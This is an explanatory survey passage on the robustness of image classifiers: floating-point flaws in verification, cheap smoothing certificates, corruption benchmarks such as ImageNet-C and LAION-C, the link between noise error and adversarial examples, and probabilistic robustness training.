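Most verifiers prove a property of a network that calculates with exact real numbers, but computers store a limited number of digits and round after almost every operation. In 32-bit arithmetic, adding 1 to 2²⁴ and then subtracting 2²⁴ gives 0, because the format cannot represent 2²⁴ + 1. The result is 1 in 64-bit arithmetic, or in 32-bit arithmetic if the subtraction comes first. Graphics cards may add numbers in an order that depends on the hardware, the software library and the number of images processed together.

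Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, showed that a dishonest supplier could exploit this. They modified a network for handwritten digits so that its behaviour depended on the precision or order of its arithmetic. One version was 98.11% accurate in 64-bit arithmetic and 0.11% accurate in 32-bit arithmetic. They tried eight well-known verifiers, and each missed at least two of the hidden changes. Running the verifier in exact arithmetic would not help, because the deployed network would still round. Szász and colleagues think that a practical solution will need strong assumptions about the computer that runs the network, such as a fixed order of operations.

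In *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, Murray (2026) tested honestly trained networks with a certifier that computes exactly and has a formal proof of its own correctness. The certifier uses a Lipschitz constant that is usually too large, but this margin did not always absorb the rounding in the network's floating-point execution. Murray found false certificates for all three image networks tested, but only at radii of about two millionths or less. Murray also attacked the certified test images at the standard radii, between 0.141 and 0.3, and found no false certificates there.

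Murray then tampered with the weights to magnify the rounding errors. Test accuracy fell by less than 2 points, and the set of certified images barely changed. The attack found 24 false certificates for one handwritten-digit network and 370 for the CIFAR-10 network, or 7.9% of the certificates issued for that network. Rounding therefore seems a minor risk for developers who train their own networks, but a serious one for anyone using a network from an untrusted source.

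A larger Lipschitz constant cannot fix the problem, because rounding can change the output by a fixed amount however close two inputs are. Murray instead calculates a separate limit on the rounding error and requires the winning score to lead by that much more. This reduced certified accuracy from 95.40% to 95.17% on the digits and from 35.95% to 16.96% on CIFAR-10. Measuring the network's errors in higher precision before deployment raised the CIFAR-10 figure to 27.52%.

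These networks are small and have no convolutions, and the method certified nothing in 16-bit arithmetic. LipNeXt trains in a 16-bit format, but its certificates rest on the usual assumption of exact arithmetic. The certificates avoid the sampling error that Hu and colleagues criticise in smoothing, but they don't fully guarantee that the running program is robust, because they don't account for rounding errors.

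### Certificates that hold on average

Zargarbashi and colleagues propose to make smoothing cheaper by allowing a limited share of false approvals. Their system replaces most certificates with a quick test called a proxy:

1. The developer collects a few hundred unlabelled images from the setting where the system will work, and runs the full smoothing certificate on each.
2. He adds noise once to each image and records the network's confidence.
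3. He sets a confidence threshold that few of the uncertified images exceed.
4. In use, the system adds noise once to each new image and approves the prediction if the confidence is above the threshold.

Suppose false approvals may affect at most 5% of inputs. An attacker can make approval more likely by altering the image, so the threshold has to meet a stricter limit on unaltered images. The smoothing theorem supplies it:

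limit = Φ( Φ⁻¹(0.05) − r/σ )

With σ = 0.5 and r = 0.14, the limit is 2.7%. The method adds one to the number of uncertified images above the threshold and divides by the total number of images plus one, so with 500 images it can allow 12 uncertified ones. At r = 0.5 the limit is 0.4%, which allows only one. At r = 0.75 the limit is below 0.1%, so with 500 images the proxy cannot approve anything.

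On ImageNet at radius 0.14, the proxy approved 56.1% of predictions, compared with 70.1% for the full certificate. The proxy needed one run of the network instead of 1,950. The system still chose the label by a vote among 50 noisy copies, so the total fell from 2,000 runs to 51. At radius 0.5, the proxy approved 29.0%, about half as many as the full certificate.

The developer can also run the full certificate whenever the proxy does not approve a prediction. This raised approvals at radius 0.14 to 72.4% and took an average of 829 runs per image. The extra 2.3 percentage points over the full certificate alone are predictions that the proxy approved without a proof.

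An ordinary smoothing certificate limits the chance of error for each image separately. The proxy's 5% limit on false approvals is an average over images, so the errors may be concentrated in a few kinds of image. If 1% of the inputs show a rare disease, every approval for those patients could be false without breaking the limit. The limit is also a share of all inputs, so if the proxy approves 56% of them, as many as 9% of its approvals could be false. Finally, the limit is an average over possible calibration sets, so the rate for any one set can exceed 5%. In one test of a vision transformer, the measured rate was 5.8%.

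The guarantee also assumes that the original images resemble those used to set the threshold. It covers an attacker who alters images but not one who chooses which images arrive, and a change of setting requires a new threshold. Zargarbashi and colleagues suggest using the proxy for tasks that can tolerate some errors, such as auditing large datasets or deciding which inputs need the full certificate. The proxy is poorly suited to a system that lets an attacker try repeatedly, because it draws new noise each time and may accept an altered image that it rejected earlier.

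## How is robustness to ordinary corruption measured?

Robustness to ordinary corruption is easier to test than robustness to attack because nobody has to search for the worst case. A tester corrupts the test images in a fixed way and counts the model's errors, and anyone who repeats the test on the same images should get the same result. The usual test for photographs is ImageNet-C, which Hendrycks and Dietterich made from ImageNet's 50,000 validation images. They wrote programs that apply 15 types of corruption at five levels of severity each, which gives 75 corrupted copies of every image.

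| Family | Types |
|---|---|
| Noise | Gaussian, shot, impulse |
| Blur | defocus, frosted glass, motion, zoom |
| Weather | snow, frost, fog, brightness |
| Digital | contrast, elastic stretching, pixelation, JPEG compression |

Shot noise comes from the discrete nature of light. Impulse noise sets scattered pixels to extreme values, as bit errors can. Some corruption types vary at random within a severity level, so no two images have the same fog pattern. CIFAR-10-C and CIFAR-100-C apply the same corruptions to small images.

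The corruptions are for testing only. Hendrycks and Dietterich discourage training on them because a network can learn to handle one corruption without becoming robust to others. In earlier work they cite, networks trained on one kind of blur still failed on other kinds. *Revisiting Batch Normalization for Improving Corruption Robustness* (2020) notes that training on Gaussian noise helps against that noise but can make a network worse at handling fog and changes of contrast.

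### Mean corruption error

Some corruptions are harder than others, so Hendrycks and Dietterich divide a model's errors by those of AlexNet, an image network from 2012. For one type of corruption, let Eₛ be the model's error rate at severity s and Aₛ be AlexNet's, with E₀ and A₀ for clean images. Then

corruption error (CE) = Σₛ Eₛ / Σₛ Aₛ

relative CE = Σₛ (Eₛ − E₀) / Σₛ (Aₛ − A₀)

Both sums run over severities 1 to 5. Averaging the CE over all 15 types gives the mean corruption error, or mCE, and averaging the relative CE gives the relative mCE. Lower is better for both. With invented error rates for fog:

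| | Clean | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Sum of 1 to 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 20% | 30% | 35% | 40% | 50% | 65% | 220 |
| AlexNet | 40% | 62% | 72% | 80% | 90% | 96% | 400 |

The model's CE is 220/400, or 55%. Relative CE is calculated after subtracting five times each model's clean error from its sum, which gives (220 − 100) / (400 − 200), or 60%. In fog, the model makes 55% as many errors as AlexNet, and fog adds 60% as many errors for the model as it does for AlexNet.

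An mCE measures a model's errors relative to AlexNet's, so it is not itself an error rate. ResNet-50 has an mCE of 76.7%, but multiplying its CEs by AlexNet's published error rates shows that it misclassifies about 61% of corrupted images. It misclassifies 23.9% of clean images.

ResNet-50's relative mCE is 105%, so corruption lowers its accuracy slightly more than it lowers AlexNet's. Gaussian noise, for example, raises ResNet-50's error rate by 47 points, to about 71%, and AlexNet's by 45 points, to 88.6%. Hendrycks and Dietterich conclude that robustness itself barely improved from AlexNet to ResNet and that the lower mCE mostly reflects better accuracy in general. But relative mCE favors weak models. AlexNet gets 43.5% of clean images wrong, so it has less accuracy to lose, and a model whose predictions didn't depend on the image would have a relative mCE of zero.

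### What the average hides

Suppose model A has a CE of 60% on every corruption, while model B has a CE of 50% on fourteen corruptions and 110% on fog. B has the better mCE, at 54% to A's 60%. But because AlexNet misclassifies 81.9% of foggy images, A misclassifies about 49% of them and B about 90%. Someone using mCE to choose between them for an outdoor camera would wrongly pick B.

In *Defending Against Image Corruptions Through Adversarial Augmentations* (2021), one version of the training method lowered a network's mCE on ImageNet-C from 82.40% to 78.26%. But the error rate on weather corruptions rose from 53.05% to 58.75%, and clean accuracy fell from 74.88% to 60.33%.

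A single network's error rate can vary greatly between corruptions. ResNet-50 misclassifies about a third of images with altered brightness and nearly three quarters of images blurred as if by frosted glass. Mitra, Kushwaha and Bießmann (2026), in *Accuracy and Robustness of Model Cascades Under Data Perturbations*, tested a small network that passes an image to a larger one when its confidence is low. The pair's accuracy fell from 92.2% on clean images to about 75% for weather and 38% for noise on CIFAR-10-C at the highest severity.

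The choice of corruptions also affects the average. *Are Adversarial Robustness and Common Perturbation Robustness Independent Attributes?* (2019) points out that ImageNet-C has three kinds of noise and four of blur but no hidden objects, shifts or rotations. Noise and blur make up nearly half of the score. Dividing by AlexNet's errors also gives more weight to corruptions that AlexNet handles well. AlexNet does much better with altered brightness than with impulse noise, so cutting a model's error rate by one percentage point lowers its mCE 1.6 times as much for brightness as for impulse noise.

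### Ways to improve the score

The most common way to improve robustness to corruption is data augmentation, which means training the network on randomly altered copies of the training images. *AugMix* (Hendrycks, Mu and colleagues, 2019) puts each image through three random chains of one to three simple operations, such as rotating the image or reducing the number of colour levels. It then averages the three results with random weights and blends that average with the original.

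If a pixel has value 100 and the chains change it to 140, 60 and 120, mixing these results with weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 gives 112. Averaging that with the original gives 106. The blending adds variety while keeping the image recognisable. An extra loss term penalises differences between the network's predicted probabilities for the original and two such mixtures, much as TRADES does for clean and attacked images.

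On CIFAR-10-C, four kinds of network had a mean error rate of 29.0% when trained with ordinary flipping and cropping, and 12.5% when trained with AugMix. On CIFAR-100-C, AugMix reduced the mean from 55.6% to 38.3%. The improvement is smaller on large photographs. *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness* (Mintun, Kirillov and Xie, 2021) reports that AugMix lowered the average error of a ResNet-50 on ImageNet-C from 58.1% to 49.2%.

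Pretraining on more images also helps. Mintun and colleagues measured an error rate of 38.1% for a ResNeXt-101 pretrained on a very large collection of loosely labelled images. This is 20 points lower than for their ordinary ResNet-50, but part of the gain must come from the larger network. Hendrycks and Dietterich's ResNeXt-101, which had no such pretraining, had an mCE of 62.2%, equivalent to an error rate of roughly 49%.

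Another approach leaves the weights alone and corrects the network's internal averages for corrupted images. Many networks use batch normalisation, which rescales internal values using their mean and standard deviation from training. Suppose one such value had a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 2 in training, and fog lowers these to 6 and 1. A value of 7 is fairly high for a foggy image, but the network still places it 1.5 standard deviations below the mean. If the system recalculates both statistics from foggy images, the same value is one standard deviation above the mean.

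A model's batch-normalization statistics can be re-estimated from corrupted images without labels. *Revisiting Batch Normalization for Improving Corruption Robustness* reports a significant improvement from this correction without retraining. *Improving robustness against common corruptions by covariate shift adaptation* (2020) combines the new statistics with those from training, which steadies the estimate when few images are available.

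This correction works best when the system receives many images with the same corruption. If most of them also show the same kind of object, the new statistics will reflect the object as well as the corruption. Transformers generally don't use batch normalisation, so the method doesn't apply to them directly. Scores obtained this way are not comparable with an ordinary mCE, because the method adapts the system to the test images.

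Removing noise from images before classifying them can increase a model's errors on corrupted images. When Hendrycks and Dietterich applied a standard noise-removal program to ResNet-50's inputs, the model's mean corruption error (mCE) rose from 76.7% to 82.1%. They think the program removed fine detail from images that had no noise in them.

### Augmentations that resemble the test

AugMix leaves out operations that appear in ImageNet-C, such as changes of contrast and brightness. Mintun and colleagues showed that leaving out identical operations is not enough. They trained networks on CIFAR-10 images with different augmentations, none of which was motion blur, and tested them on motion blur. Geometric augmentations helped a lot, but colour augmentations did not help. Overlaying slightly shifted copies of an image creates an effect much like motion blur.

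They then trained a network with each of the 512 possible combinations of nine simple operations. To compare an augmentation with a corruption, they measured how each changed the values in the last hidden layer of an ordinary network, and took the distance from the corruption to the nearest of 100,000 augmentation samples. For 12 of the 15 corruptions, this distance had a rank correlation above 0.6 with the error rate, where 1 would mean that sorting the combinations by distance or by error gave the same order. A few training images similar to the corruption were enough to keep error low. In a mixture of impulse noise and motion blur, error on impulse noise stayed low until almost none of the training images contained that noise.

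If augmentations help because they resemble the test corruptions, they should help less on corruptions they do not resemble. Mintun and colleagues created 30 new corruptions and kept the ten that differed most from those in ImageNet-C. They set the severities so that an ordinarily trained network had about the same error rate on the new test, ImageNet-C-bar, as on ImageNet-C. The table gives the error rates of ResNet-50 networks on both tests. Patch Gaussian adds noise to square patches of the training images, and DeepAugment alters images by passing them through another network whose internal computations have been distorted.

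| Training | ImageNet-C | ImageNet-C-bar | Gain on C | Gain on C-bar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 58.1% | 57.7% | | |
| AutoAugment | 55.0% | 55.7% | 3.1 points | 2.0 points |
| Patch Gaussian | 49.3% | 56.6% | 8.8 points | 1.1 points |
| AugMix | 49.2% | 52.4% | 8.9 points | 5.3 points |
| DeepAugment with AugMix | 41.0% | 48.3% | 17.1 points | 9.4 points |

Patch Gaussian and AugMix perform equally well on ImageNet-C, but on the new corruptions AugMix keeps more than half of its gain and Patch Gaussian keeps only an eighth. Greater difficulty alone does not explain these drops, because five networks that did not rely mainly on augmentation showed no consistent loss, and the pretrained ResNeXt-101's error rose only from 38.1% to 39.2%.

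As with any short list of corruptions, results on ImageNet-C-bar depend on which types it includes. Without two of its ten types, Patch Gaussian's error rate would be 57.2%, against 57.4% for ordinary training. Mintun and colleagues suggest splitting corruption types the way data is split, using some for development and holding back a dissimilar set for the final test. Hendrycks and Dietterich provided four extra types for development, but Mintun and colleagues consider these too similar to the other 15.

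### Corruptions that follow the scene

ImageNet-C treats a photograph as a flat surface. Its fog doesn't get thicker with distance, and its motion blur moves near and far objects by the same amount. Kar, Yeo and colleagues (2022), in *3D Common Corruptions and Data Augmentation*, use the distance to each point in the scene. For fog they apply the standard optical formula

foggy value = t × original value + (1 − t) × fog brightness, with t = e^(−βd)

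Here d is the distance, β sets the thickness of the fog, and t is the fraction of the object's light that reaches the camera. Suppose β is 0.03 per metre, the fog has a brightness of 200 and a dark car has a brightness of 60. At 10 metres, t is 0.74 and the car appears with a brightness of 96. At 50 metres, t is 0.22 and the car appears with a brightness of 169, close to that of the fog.

ImageNet photographs don't record how far objects are from the camera, so ImageNet-3DCC, the version for classifiers, uses another network to estimate the distances. On scenes with known distances, a model's errors on images corrupted using estimated distances had a correlation of 0.79 with its errors on images corrupted using the true distances. Kar and colleagues also compared their focus effects with those of commercial image-editing software and found a correlation of 0.80. They did not compare their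 corruptions with labelled photographs of the real conditions, which are expensive to collect.

Classifiers ranked in roughly the same order on ImageNet-3DCC as on ImageNet-C, with some exceptions. For example, adding AugMix to DeepAugment helped much less on ImageNet-3DCC. In a different task, estimating which way surfaces face, training on ImageNet-C's corruptions reduced a network's error on those corruptions by 10% but its error on the 3D corruptions by only 3%. Adding the more realistic 3D augmentations reduced both errors further.

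### Models trained on web images

ImageNet's images are mostly clean, so blur and noise were new to the networks of 2019. Many recent models learn from billions of web images, where foggy, blurred and heavily compressed pictures are common. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) argue in *LAION-C* that when such a model scores well on ImageNet-C, the score may show only that it has seen these corruptions before. They easily found examples by searching LAION, a public collection of web images, for the names of ImageNet-C's corruptions.

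LAION-C, a proposed replacement for ImageNet-C, has six distortions designed to be rare even on the web. One rebuilds the image as a mosaic of other pictures, and another covers it with small stickers cut from other photographs. The model has to choose among 16 broad classes, such as "dog" or "boat". LAION-C is farther from LAION than ImageNet-C is, at about 70 compared with 40 on a measure based on FID, which scores how much two sets of images differ.

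Li and colleagues also cite the models' lower accuracy on LAION-C as evidence that the distortions are unfamiliar. This evidence is weaker, because they set the highest severity so that either people or a mid-sized model would do no better than chance, and the lower accuracy may simply reflect that difficulty. Mintun and colleagues avoided this problem by making their new test about as hard as the old one. The search results and the FID comparison do not depend on difficulty, so they still support the claim that the distortions are unfamiliar.

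The table gives accuracy on LAION-C, averaged over severity levels. Nineteen students took the same test in a laboratory, with 2.5 seconds to look at each image.

| | All six | Glitches | Brightness checkerboard | Stickers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, trained on ImageNet only | 19.9% | 20.8% | 23.4% | 7.0% |
| ViT-H, pretrained on LAION | 57.3% | 69.8% | 88.2% | 24.6% |
| EVA-G, pretrained on 30 million images | 67.5% | 70.8% | 97.2% | 53.4% |
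| GPT-4o | 54.1% | 65.1% | 80.1% | 36.5% |
| Average person | 47.0% | 71.0% | 53.1% | 29.1% |
| Best person on each distortion | 55.2% | 78.7% | 63.4% | 35.7% |

The best models did better overall than the best people, although several older networks were less than half as accurate as the average person. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so its result probably understates what current commercial models can do. At the highest severity, stickers hide about 92% of the object, and Li and colleagues suspect that some models infer it from the visible background, which would not help elsewhere.

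LAION-C will stay useful only if developers don't train on it. When Li and colleagues trained ViT-H on it as an experiment, the model's average accuracy rose from 57% to 88%.

The leading models now score so similarly on ImageNet-C that the test hardly separates them. Small networks trained from scratch still lose much of their accuracy on corrupted images. The pair of networks that Mitra and colleagues tested fell from 74.4% accuracy on clean CIFAR-100 images to about 10% under the heaviest noise.

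Whether it matters that a model saw a corruption during training depends on how the score will be used. If a developer wants a model to work in fog, its accuracy on foggy images is informative even if it learned about fog from the web. The same score is poor evidence that the model will cope with a corruption nobody anticipated. LAION-C is a better test of that, but it includes distortions that ordinary camera faults don't produce, such as turning a photograph into a mosaic.

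### What a severity level means

The mCE weights all five severities equally, so the thickest fog counts as much as the thinnest. The benchmark does not include data on how often each severity occurs, so an operator cannot use an mCE to estimate how many errors to expect in a year.

Severity 3 in ImageNet-C is a setting that the designers chose for each type of corruption, not a physical quantity. Kar and colleagues adjusted their levels so that their images would be about as similar to the originals as ImageNet-C's are. Mintun and colleagues matched error rates, and Li and colleagues chose levels at which accuracy ranged from nearly perfect down to chance.

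Even within one benchmark, the same severity level can affect accuracy very differently depending on the type of corruption. In Mitra and colleagues' test on CIFAR-100-C, the mildest noise reduced accuracy to about 46%, nearly as low as the 42% under the most severe weather.

To test for a particular sensor fault, an engineer would have to measure the fault and set the corruption program to match it. Fog could be matched this way when distances are known in metres. With β = 0.03, 5% of an object's light reaches a camera 100 metres away. Meteorologists would call that a visibility of 100 metres, and weather stations record visibility. ImageNet-C's fog ignores distance, so none of its five levels corresponds to a particular visibility.

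## How are failures under random noise related to adversarial ones?

A network can correctly classify 99% of the noisy copies of an image and still have an adversarial example very close to the original. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues argue in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (2019) that this is unsurprising. For Gaussian noise, a theorem links the share of noisy copies a model misclassifies to the distance to the nearest errors.

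### From an error rate to a distance

Suppose a tester adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every colour value of an image, and a linear model misclassifies a share μ of the copies, with μ below one half. The decision boundary then lies at an ℓ2 distance of

d = −σΦ⁻¹(μ)

from the original image, however many pixels the image has. This is the radius σΦ⁻¹(p) from randomised smoothing, with p = 1 − μ. With σ = 0.1 and μ = 1%, Φ⁻¹(μ) is about −2.33 and d is 0.23.

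Random noise is much longer than the smallest change an attacker needs. Noise with standard deviation σ has a typical length of σ√n on an image with n colour values. At σ = 0.1, that is 5.5 for a CIFAR-10 image and about 39 for a colour image of 224 × 224 pixels. On the larger image, noise of this length causes an error one time in a hundred, while an attacker can cause one with a change about 170 times shorter. Almost all of the noise goes in directions that have no effect on the answer.

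Networks are not linear, but the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality covers every classifier. It states that if a model misclassifies a share μ of the noisy copies, at least half of the copies lie within −σΦ⁻¹(μ) of an error. More generally,

share of noisy copies within distance r of an error ≥ Φ( Φ⁻¹(μ) + r/σ )

In the example, 1% of the noisy copies are errors. At least 9% lie within 0.1 of an error, 37% within 0.2 and 95% within 0.4. A flat boundary keeps errors as far as possible from the typical noisy copy, so a more complicated boundary cannot lower these percentages.

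The table gives the distance for σ = 0.1 at several error rates.

| Noisy copies misclassified | At least half of the copies lie this close to an error |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.13 |
| 1% | 0.23 |
| 0.1% | 0.31 |
| 1 in a million | 0.48 |
| 1 in a billion | 0.60 |

Reducing the error rate under noise from 1% to one in a billion raises the distance only from 0.23 to 0.60. For half of the noisy copies to withstand attacks within the usual CIFAR-10 ℓ2 budget of 0.5, the model could misclassify at most about 3 in ten million copies. Ford and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network was far from that rate even after training on noise. For about 40% of test images, it misclassified at least 0.1% of the noisy copies.

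### What the theorem does not cover

The theorem is about the distance from a noisy copy to the nearest error, and the original image may be much farther from any error. For example, a CIFAR-10 classifier could be right everywhere inside a sphere around the original image and wrong everywhere outside it, with a radius that leaves 1% of the noisy copies outside. With σ = 0.1, the typical noisy copy would be about 0.16 from an error, but the original would be 5.7 away.

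Real networks don't seem to behave like that. Ford and colleagues used PGD to search for the error nearest to each original image, and for most images the distance was close to what the linear formula predicts. For example, under noise with σ = 0.08, a network labelled 0.1% of the noisy copies of a panda photograph "miniature poodle". The formula predicts that the nearest such error is 0.25 from the photograph, and the attack found one at 0.19. An attack that allowed any wrong label found an error at 0.024. The formula was least accurate for the adversarially trained network, whose errors were farther away than predicted.

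The theorem also assumes that the noise is Gaussian and independent for each colour value, that distance is measured in the ℓ2 norm, and that noise never changes the correct label. It therefore does not cover fog or low contrast. Ford and colleagues measured accuracy on CIFAR-10-C for networks trained in different ways.

| Training | All corruptions | Shot noise | Glass blur | Fog | Contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
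| Ordinary | 76.3% | 59.3% | 51.1% | 90.4% | 92.2% |
| Adversarial | 80.9% | 82.8% | 80.2% | 72.7% | 77.0% |
| With Gaussian noise, σ up to 0.1 | 81.2% | 91.8% | 79.6% | 71.5% | 58.9% |

Adversarial training and noise training both improved the average but made the network much worse in fog and at low contrast. Robustness to noise can also be very specific. An ImageNet network trained with Gaussian noise was 57% accurate on the heaviest Gaussian noise in ImageNet-C when the researchers generated the noise themselves, but only 10% accurate on the benchmark's published files, which contain the same kind of noise after JPEG compression.

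Ford and colleagues recommend testing new defences in random noise as a quick check. Several defences that relied on masked gradients, including JPEG compression and random resizing, did no better in Gaussian noise than an undefended network, which a tester could have found without designing an attack. However, a defence that works can also fail this check. Mądry and colleagues' network for handwritten digits resists small ℓ∞ changes, but in noise with σ = 0.3 it was 78.2% accurate, compared with 96.9% for an ordinary network. It appears to have learned to compare each pixel with a threshold, which removes small changes but not large ones.

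### Estimating a small probability

To estimate probabilistic robustness, let s be the highest score of any wrong label minus the score of the correct one, so that the model fails when s reaches zero. Then

failure probability at x = Pr[ s(x + δ) ≥ 0 ], for δ drawn from a stated distribution

and probabilistic robustness is 1 minus this.

With plain random sampling, the relative error of the estimated failure probability is roughly 1 divided by the square root of the number of failures seen, so a tester needs to see 100 failures to get the error down to about 10%. That takes 10,000 draws if the failure probability is 1%, but 100 million if it is one in a million. If N draws produce no failures, the tester can say with 95% confidence only that the probability is below about 3/N.

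Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018), in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, use a method called adaptive multilevel splitting, which reaches rare failures through a series of more common events:

1. Run the network on 10,000 random perturbations and rank them by s.
2. Keep the 1,000 with the highest s, and take the lowest s among them as the new level.
3. Copy these at random until there are 10,000 again. Then move each copy many times in small random steps, rejecting any step that takes s below the level.
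4. Repeat from the ranking until the level reaches zero.

Each round keeps a tenth of the samples, so it multiplies the estimate by 0.1. If 40% of the samples are failures after ten such rounds, the estimated failure probability is 0.1¹⁰ × 0.4, or 4 in 100 billion. With 1,000 steps per copy, as in Webb and colleagues' first experiment, this estimate takes about 100 million runs of the network. Plain sampling would need about 2.5 trillion runs to find 100 failures. For a failure probability of 1%, plain sampling needs fewer runs.

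If the model cannot fail, the level never reaches zero. The program therefore stops when its estimate falls below a chosen limit and reports zero. This result does not prove that no failure exists. The estimate can also be biased if the copies move too few times, because they remain too similar to one another.

Webb and colleagues tested splitting on a small network that predicts whether two cars will collide. Exact verifiers settled all 500 properties in the test and showed that the network could violate 172 of them. Plain sampling missed 8 of the 172 even with ten billion samples per property, while splitting found violations of all 172. A typical splitting run took about 3 seconds, compared with 3 minutes for plain sampling. According to Zhang and colleagues, later estimators that use the network's internal calculations are even more efficient.

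### Is a small failure probability enough?

Webb and colleagues argue that for many uses, a failure probability is more useful than knowing whether an adversarial example exists. A network that recognises objects in front of an autonomous vehicle will almost certainly have some adversarial examples, and it is probably too large for an exact verifier. The manufacturer still has to decide whether the vehicle is safe enough to sell. Knowing that an adversarial example exists does not help much with that decision, but the manufacturer can compare a failure probability with an acceptable level of risk.

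This is a good argument when disturbances are accidental, as with sensor noise, and the tester's distribution resembles the real one. It fails against an attacker, who does not choose perturbations at random. Even if a model fails on only one noisy copy in a billion at σ = 0.1, the typical copy lies within 0.60 of an error, and an attacker can follow the gradient towards it. Adversarial examples can even have zero probability, for instance if they all lie on a thin surface, and random sampling will then never find one. Webb and colleagues accept that against an effective adversary, the distance to the nearest counterexample may matter more than how common counterexamples are.

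A failure probability for one image is also not a failure rate for a system, which depends on which images the system receives.

### Training for random perturbations

The simplest way to improve probabilistic robustness is to add random noise to the training images. Risk-based methods give more weight to the noisy copies with the highest losses. One of them minimises the conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average loss over a chosen share of the worst copies. Suppose eight of ten noisy copies of an image have a loss of 0.1, and the other two have losses of 0.9 and 2.1. Ordinary noise training minimises the average of all ten losses, 0.38, while CVaR training on the worst fifth minimises the average of the two highest, 1.5.

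A hybrid method, AT-PR, runs PGD from several starting points and looks for the adversarial example surrounded by the largest region of inputs that all fool the network. It then trains on that example, since removing the largest region should reduce the failure probability most.

Zhang and colleagues compared such methods with adversarial training in PRBench (November 2025), which covers 229 models, 13 training methods and 7 datasets. They conclude that adversarial training usually improves both worst-case and probabilistic robustness, and that methods designed for probabilistic robustness keep more clean accuracy. The table gives results for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 under uniform noise of up to 0.03 or 0.12 per colour value. The last two columns show probabilistic robustness multiplied by clean accuracy, which approximates the share of all noisy images that the network classifies correctly.

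| Training | Clean | AutoAttack | Robustness, 0.03 | Robustness, 0.12 | All images, 0.03 | All images, 0.12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.85% | 0% | 97.64% | 47.07% | 93% | 45% |
| Uniform noise | 94.17% | 0% | 99.12% | 70.48% | 93% | 66% |
| CVaR | 89.91% | 0% | 98.67% | 68.27% | 89% | 61% |
| AT-PR | 86.35% | 44.01% | 99.68% | 95.46% | 86% | 82% |
| Adversarial (PGD) | 83.83% | 46.34% | 99.63% | 94.85% | 84% | 80% |

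Zhang and colleagues leave out images that the network misclassifies without noise, because consistently giving the same wrong answer is not robustness. They quote an earlier paper that assigns such images a robustness of zero, which is different from leaving them out. If these images count as zero, ordinary and noise-trained networks do best under light noise, and adversarially trained networks are ahead only under heavy noise.

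Training with Gaussian noise instead of uniform noise narrows the difference further. The resulting network had 93.32% clean accuracy and 85.32% probabilistic robustness under uniform noise of 0.12, so it too would classify about 80% of all images correctly under that noise. Zhang and colleagues suggest that there may be little practical need for separate methods to improve probabilistic robustness. Their figures support this for heavy noise or for a system that must also resist attackers. For light sensor noise alone, adversarial training lowers accuracy by about 10 points with very little benefit.

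An average can also hide failures concentrated on a few images. The ordinary network's average robustness at 0.03 was 97.64%, but about one in ten of its correctly classified images failed more than 1% of the time. After adversarial training, only one in fifty did.

One pass through the training data took 3 seconds with uniform noise, 30 with PGD, 61 with CVaR and 160 with AT-PR. The CVaR network's accuracy was 33.45% under 20 steps of PGD but 0% under an attack with Carlini and Wagner's loss, which suggests masked gradients.

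### Probabilistic adversarial training

In September 2026 Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir (2026), in *Probabilistic Adversarial Training*, proposed a method with a mathematical lower bound on probabilistic robustness. They write the bound in terms of the divergence between two probability distributions, but it simplifies to

failure probability ≤ average loss under noise / smallest loss of any failure

When a model fails, the correct label's probability is at most one half, so the loss is at least ln 2, or about 0.69. An average loss of 0.07 therefore means the model fails at most about 10% of the time. Ordinary noise training already lowers this average loss directly, so the bound alone does not explain why a new method should do better.

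The new method draws its training examples with Langevin dynamics, which combines random noise with gradient steps that raise the loss and keep the image close to the original. Because this favors difficult examples, the theory requires a correction, using weights that fall steeply as the loss rises. Those weights would give the hardest images almost no influence, so the team uses much gentler ones, proportional to exp(−β × loss). With β = 0.001, for example, the weights for losses of 1 and 5 differ by only 0.4%. The team proves in an appendix that a looser bound still holds.

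The table shows the results for a WideResNet-50-2 on CIFAR-100. MART is a form of adversarial training that emphasises misclassified images.

| Training | Clean | PGD attack | Robustness, noise scale 0.1 | Robustness, noise scale 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 70.41% | 0% | 25.51% | 6.24% |
| Adversarial (PGD) | 49.55% | 24.04% | 92.06% | 58.99% |
| MART | 42.61% | 24.67% | 92.03% | 66.51% |
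| Probabilistic adversarial | 49.95% | 17.26% | 92.28% | 67.12% |

At the larger noise scale, the new method scored 8 points higher than PGD training under noise but 7 points lower under attack. The tradeoff was worse on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18, where the method gained 3.6 points and lost 13.3. Many of these robustness figures are far higher than clean accuracy, so the figures must exclude images that the network gets wrong without noise. When they are multiplied by clean accuracy to cover all images, the new method still leads on CIFAR-100 at scale 0.2, with about 34% of images right, compared with 29% for PGD training and 28% for MART.

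The weights' contribution is less certain. Removing them lowered robustness at scale 0.2 from 67.12% to 63.98% on this network, but made almost no difference on a ResNet-18 (59.78% with the weights and 59.83% without). Since the weights are probably almost equal, some of the drop on the first network may be chance variation between training runs. The comparison also leaves out networks trained only on random noise, which in PRBench did better than adversarial training on all images when the noise was light.

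## Do test scores predict accuracy on new data?

Tests with corruption, noise or attacks all alter images from an existing test set, whereas a model in use receives new images. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) studied a mild version of this change by rebuilding the ImageNet test set. They collected 10,000 new photographs from Flickr, as the original team had, and asked crowd workers to check the labels using a close copy of the original labelling task. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points, but the ranking of the models barely changed. The best model on the old photographs came third on the new ones, and AlexNet stayed in 64th place.

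Newer models tended to lose slightly less accuracy on the new test set than older ones. If the losses came from developers tuning models on the old test set for almost ten years, newer models should have lost the most, because they had benefited from more tuning. Recht and colleagues accept that tuning might have contributed equally to every model's drop, which they could not have detected from their data.

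The choice of photographs mattered much more. The team recorded each image's selection frequency, the share of workers who agreed that it showed the labelled object. Average accuracy was 2.1 points higher than on the original test when the team kept only the photographs that workers selected most often, and 11.8 points lower when it matched the selection frequencies of the original images. Both sets came from the same pool, and the team had removed wrongly labelled images from both.

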